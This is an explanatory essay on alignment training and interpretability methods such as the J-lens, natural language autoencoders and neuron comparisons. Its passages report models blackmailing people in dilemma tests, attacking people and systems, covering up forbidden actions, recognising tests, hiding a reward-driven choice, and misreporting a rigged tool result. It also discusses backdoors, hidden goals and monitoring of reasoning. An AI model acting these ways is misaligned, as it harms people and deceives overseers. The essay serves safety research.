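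The advice data also generalised best to an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour in the tests but not in audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such data. This kind of training can leave a developer worse off, because most of the misbehaviour remains and the tests no longer reliably detect it.

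The advice data differed from the dilemmas in quality as well as setting. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Some of the advice data's advantage therefore probably comes from better answers, so the result doesn't show that training data should look as little like the test as possible.

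Two other methods worked without showing Claude how to act in a conversation. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool definitions to ordinary safety training also helped, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

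Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's safety training had a gap. The training consisted mostly of chats, so when Claude acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what its pre-training text suggests an AI would do. Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which supports this explanation. The explanation fits the persona theory from the previous section and is entirely behavioural, since it refers to the training text, the situation and the answers, but not to any part of the network.

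Searching for behavioural methods is also getting easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The best methods substantially reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents need a benchmark that measures the failure. Nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

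### What knowledge of the mechanism would have to add

An account of the internals would improve on this only if it did something that a low-compute search over training data can't. It might, for example, show what a model has learned before a test reveals it. On the dilemma tests, a model that has learned to recognise dilemmas of a certain type looks the same as one that has learned to care about the people in them. Kutasov and colleagues could tell their models apart only by auditing them in other situations, and an audit can't cover every situation.

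Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their models had planted faults, such as backdoors, the broadly malicious behaviour that can follow from training on insecure code, and traits that a model picks up from another model's seemingly unrelated data. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the comparison led to methods that find them from the weights. Fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons should remain useful afterwards. However, deliberately planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and an auditor would need the original model for the comparison.

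Shone and Dunlap's work on unlearning gives their clearest example of what a score can miss. Developers use unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks, and usually judge it by whether the model now fails related questions. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The methods whose effects generalised seem to work rather like a backdoor in reverse, with the dangerous topic acting as a trigger that makes the model fail. A developer who saw only the lower score could mistake either kind of model for one that had forgotten. The difference between hidden and forgotten knowledge matters once someone with access to the weights tries to switch the trigger off.

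## Does useful interpretation require the full mechanism?

Developers have to look at more than a model's answers to find out whether it has lost the knowledge needed to carry out a cyberattack or still has that knowledge but its answers don't show it. Researchers disagree about how much more developers need to examine. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues analysed tiny transformers and compared the long-term aim of this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Three groups, at Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Anthropic, now disagree about whether to pursue that aim.

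### Starting from a task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. In its new approach, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then looks for a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress on the problem. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops something more complicated only if these fail.

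Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, without having to work out how the model recognised a test, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it.

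But a steering vector can also change behaviour in other ways, so some of the 8% could be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of the work. The simple method got a result quickly, but interpreting it requires some understanding of what the vector does.

The team's experience with SAEs in 2024 was a large part of why it changed course. For months it tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned much more once it applied SAEs to tasks. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes SAEs as good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than steering vectors and probes when researchers already know which concept they want.

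Critics object that this approach rewards whatever beats a baseline. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than prompting or fine-tuning, yet they have to beat them on the same score. Researchers would keep a method that raises the score even if it teaches them nothing about the model and discard a real discovery that doesn't raise it, and over time they may stop asking what they have learned.

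Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another group to identify it, or researchers can use their account of a behaviour to predict which small change to the prompt will stop it. This answers much of the objection, provided that the task has no shortcut. Nanda and colleagues warn about shortcuts themselves, noting that a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark made of such statements but miss strategic deception.

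### The case for the whole mechanism

The best argument for a full account is that a partial one can't rule out mechanisms it misses. If a deception probe detects nothing, the model may be honest, or it may be deceiving people in a way that the probe's training examples didn't cover. With a full account, a researcher could check whether any part of the model produces such deception.

For years, superposition seemed to make a complete account of a neural network unattainable. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image classifier InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. He describes the improved classifier as the first non-trivial network that feels mostly understood. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, researchers can again study the network directly instead of through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and AI agents can run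 very large numbers of experiments.

An image classifier processes each picture once, but a language model working as an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens, each of which affects those that follow. Nanda and colleagues list this as an obstacle separate from superposition, along with tool use and the tendency of later components to compensate for ablated ones. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons per token. At that rate, a record of the neurons an agent needed to write 50,000 tokens would contain about 14 billion activations. AI agents could label them all, but a person would still need a summary, and someone would have to decide what to leave out.

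testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with non-public architectures, though at least some of the work probably carries over.

The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Nanda and colleagues want ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but they think an additional researcher would usually achieve more by working on a concrete task. They also insist on judging the ambitious work by its practical results, which is harder to accept for someone who expects most of the benefits to come when that work is nearly complete.

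### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team was long the leading example of the ambitious programme, with the main aim of breaking models down into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also developing accounts of model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

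Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model does more of its reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to read its activations.

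Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. An investigator wants to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the situation prompted the action. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts, so developers need better ways to anticipate its effects.

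These reasons are mostly about urgency. They don't show that a full decomposition is impossible, and Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons only weeks before the announcement. But a team investigating an incident can't wait for a complete account of the model. In 2026 Anthropic introduced two methods that give faster answers by turning activations into words.

### The J-lens: reading what a model is poised to say

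Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, to interpret the output of single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced it in July to read the residual stream as a whole. For any activation, it lists the tokens that the activation tends to make the model say, either next or later in the text. Building the lens takes three steps:

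1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of text like its pre-training data.
2. At each position in a chosen layer, calculate how a tiny change in the stream would alter the final layer's stream at that position and every later one. These slopes form a matrix called a Jacobian.
3. Average the matrices over all positions and passages to get one matrix for the layer.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final stream into probabilities:

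J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

Here U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's normalisation step. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J(ℓ), which amounts to assuming that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The two methods agree closely near the end of the model, but the J-lens also gives readable results in earlier layers.

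Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular context. Suppose a direction in the stream raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of three passages. Another direction raises the logit of "eight" by 3 in the first passage but lowers it by 2 in the second and by 1 in the third. The average effects are 1 and 0, so only the first direction appears in the readout.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but "spider" appears in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. The correct answer is "8". To test whether the model uses "spider" to answer, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". The lens gives each token its own direction in the residual stream. If an activation contained 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 of the "ant" direction, the swap would change it to 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leave the rest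 of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer was "6".

On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the step typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

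In a further test, the researchers built a vector for the unspoken step in each of 90 questions. They did this without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same step in different ways. To compare what the lens can read with what it can't, they then split each vector into a readable part, which is the best approximation that 25 of the lens's token directions can give, and the remainder.

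| What the researchers swapped | Share of the vector's variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own direction for the word | – | 60% |
| Readable part of the vector | roughly 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | roughly 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable part held at its original values | roughly 85–90% | 6% |

A small, readable part of the representation has most of the effect on the model's answers to these questions, and the rest acts mainly by changing that part in later layers.

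Gurnee and colleagues compare this readable part to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, where a small amount of information is available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), describes several close similarities to the human workspace. If the comparison holds, one representation should serve many purposes, and to some extent it does. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Of 192 such swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the right new answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst.

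### What the J-lens leaves out

The readable part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and a lot of the computation happens in the rest. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable part. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" was in the readout on both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. A word can therefore appear in the readout without the model using that concept for the task at hand.

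The lens also has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write, unless researchers extend it. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version reduces some of the noise. They group similar activations, fit a separate matrix to each group, and combine the matrices using learned weights, which help mostly by discarding groups that give poor readouts.

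A readout doesn't show how the model arrived at a concept or which later parts use it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests thinking of a model's computation as a graph in which concepts combine into more refined concepts. The lens finds some of the nodes in this graph, but researchers have to find the edges by intervening or building a circuit.

A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. In a model that its developers had trained to exploit errors in how its answers were scored, the readouts included "reward" and "bias". The readouts might include the same words if a model were reading an article about this problem. The person reading the list has to infer the connection, and can easily get it wrong.

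### Natural language autoencoders: rebuilding an activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and describes it in under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone, and needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from. If the prediction is close to the original, the description must have carried information about the activation.

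Neither copy can do this without training:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many passages. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. The verbalizer then describes new activations without seeing any summaries, and the reconstructor rebuilds them.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its own error on the same descriptions.

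The second and third steps repeat many times. The researchers measure progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The first step alone scores about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs score 0.6 to 0.8.

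This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a subtler code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only a little, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

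### Do the descriptions match what the model does?

One test edits a description of an activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing the couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

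That edit contained the word "mouse", which the researchers hoped to see, so it may have made the word more likely in general. A second edit avoids this problem because it named no number. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a hint in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, and the effect was larger than that of adding a random vector.

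NLAs can also detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested when its responses don't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the NLA's description of any of them suggested it. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure, and in seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

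Nobody can check these results directly, because there is no independent record of what the model suspected. The researchers instead tried changes that ought to affect its suspicion. Awareness as measured by the NLA rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. When they made test prompts more realistic, it fell or stayed the same. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but not that the percentages are accurate. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and such errors were independent, taking 50 descriptions per response would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. In the blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, probably because the 50 tokens usually missed the place where it said so.

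The most practical test was the hidden-goal task that Nanda and colleagues recommend for measuring understanding. It used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model had learned about these errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI agent with an NLA could trace the model's odd behaviour to this cause without access to any of the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help.

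However, agents that could search the pre-training data did well without an NLA, and adding one brought no benefit. They searched for "reward model" or a similar term and found the fictional study almost at once. So with the right data, agents could solve even a task about understanding a model's internals without examining them. In most real cases nobody knows in advance which data to search. Agents with the full training data tended to look in the wrong part of it, and they did benefit from the NLA.

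### Fluent and wrong

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, a historical work that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims about a text's theme are more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't lower it.

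The reward partly explains this, because a false claim lowers it only slightly if the claim still moves the reconstruction in roughly the right direction. For example, naming a famous Korean chronicle does suggest Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

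A reader can check a description's claims about the passage by reading the passage. A claim that Claude suspects a trick can't be checked this way, and the error rate for such claims is unknown. The verbalizer is a large language model, so it could infer a plausible suspicion that the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to which sentence, and a description's fluency doesn't indicate whether it is correct.

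A description could also have a high reconstruction score and still miss the information that affects the model's answer. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the J-lens results suggest that 10 to 15% of a representation's variance can have most of the effect on an answer. The choice of layer can also cause a description to miss important information. In the hidden-goal task, an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular errors in the scoring but never the general idea of exploiting them, which appeared in descriptions from a layer just before the middle.

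### Using one level to check another

Neuroscientists also have to work with partial accounts at different levels. He et al. argue that interpretability researchers should follow neuroscientists' example and study a model at several levels, with different tools for each. Findings at one level then limit which accounts researchers can accept at the others.

When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text whose lines have a fixed width, it breaks them in about the right place, but the J-lens readout contains no numbers. Swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties doesn't change the breaks. The model couldn't place them without some information about length, and the earlier circuit study of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed how a model can track it, so the count probably exists in a form the lens doesn't read. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readout,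 the model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65".

Evidence from a circuit can also correct or support a description in words. In an audit of Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. We can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the model misread the result, trusted its own calculation or meant to deceive the user.

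The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They checked the claim about 491 with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than an "ends in 92" feature active on the tool's result did. If no such features had been active before the tool ran, that claim would have been doubtful. The graph doesn't test whether the model meant to deceive. The researchers built it after reading the descriptions, so they knew what to look for.

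Findings about internals can also lead to new predictions about behaviour. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, although the training included no examples of the better behaviour. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout in those situations, and ablating the new representations undid most of the improvement. The improvement alone would have been much weaker evidence, because training on ethical text can improve behaviour in other ways, as Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution had already shown.
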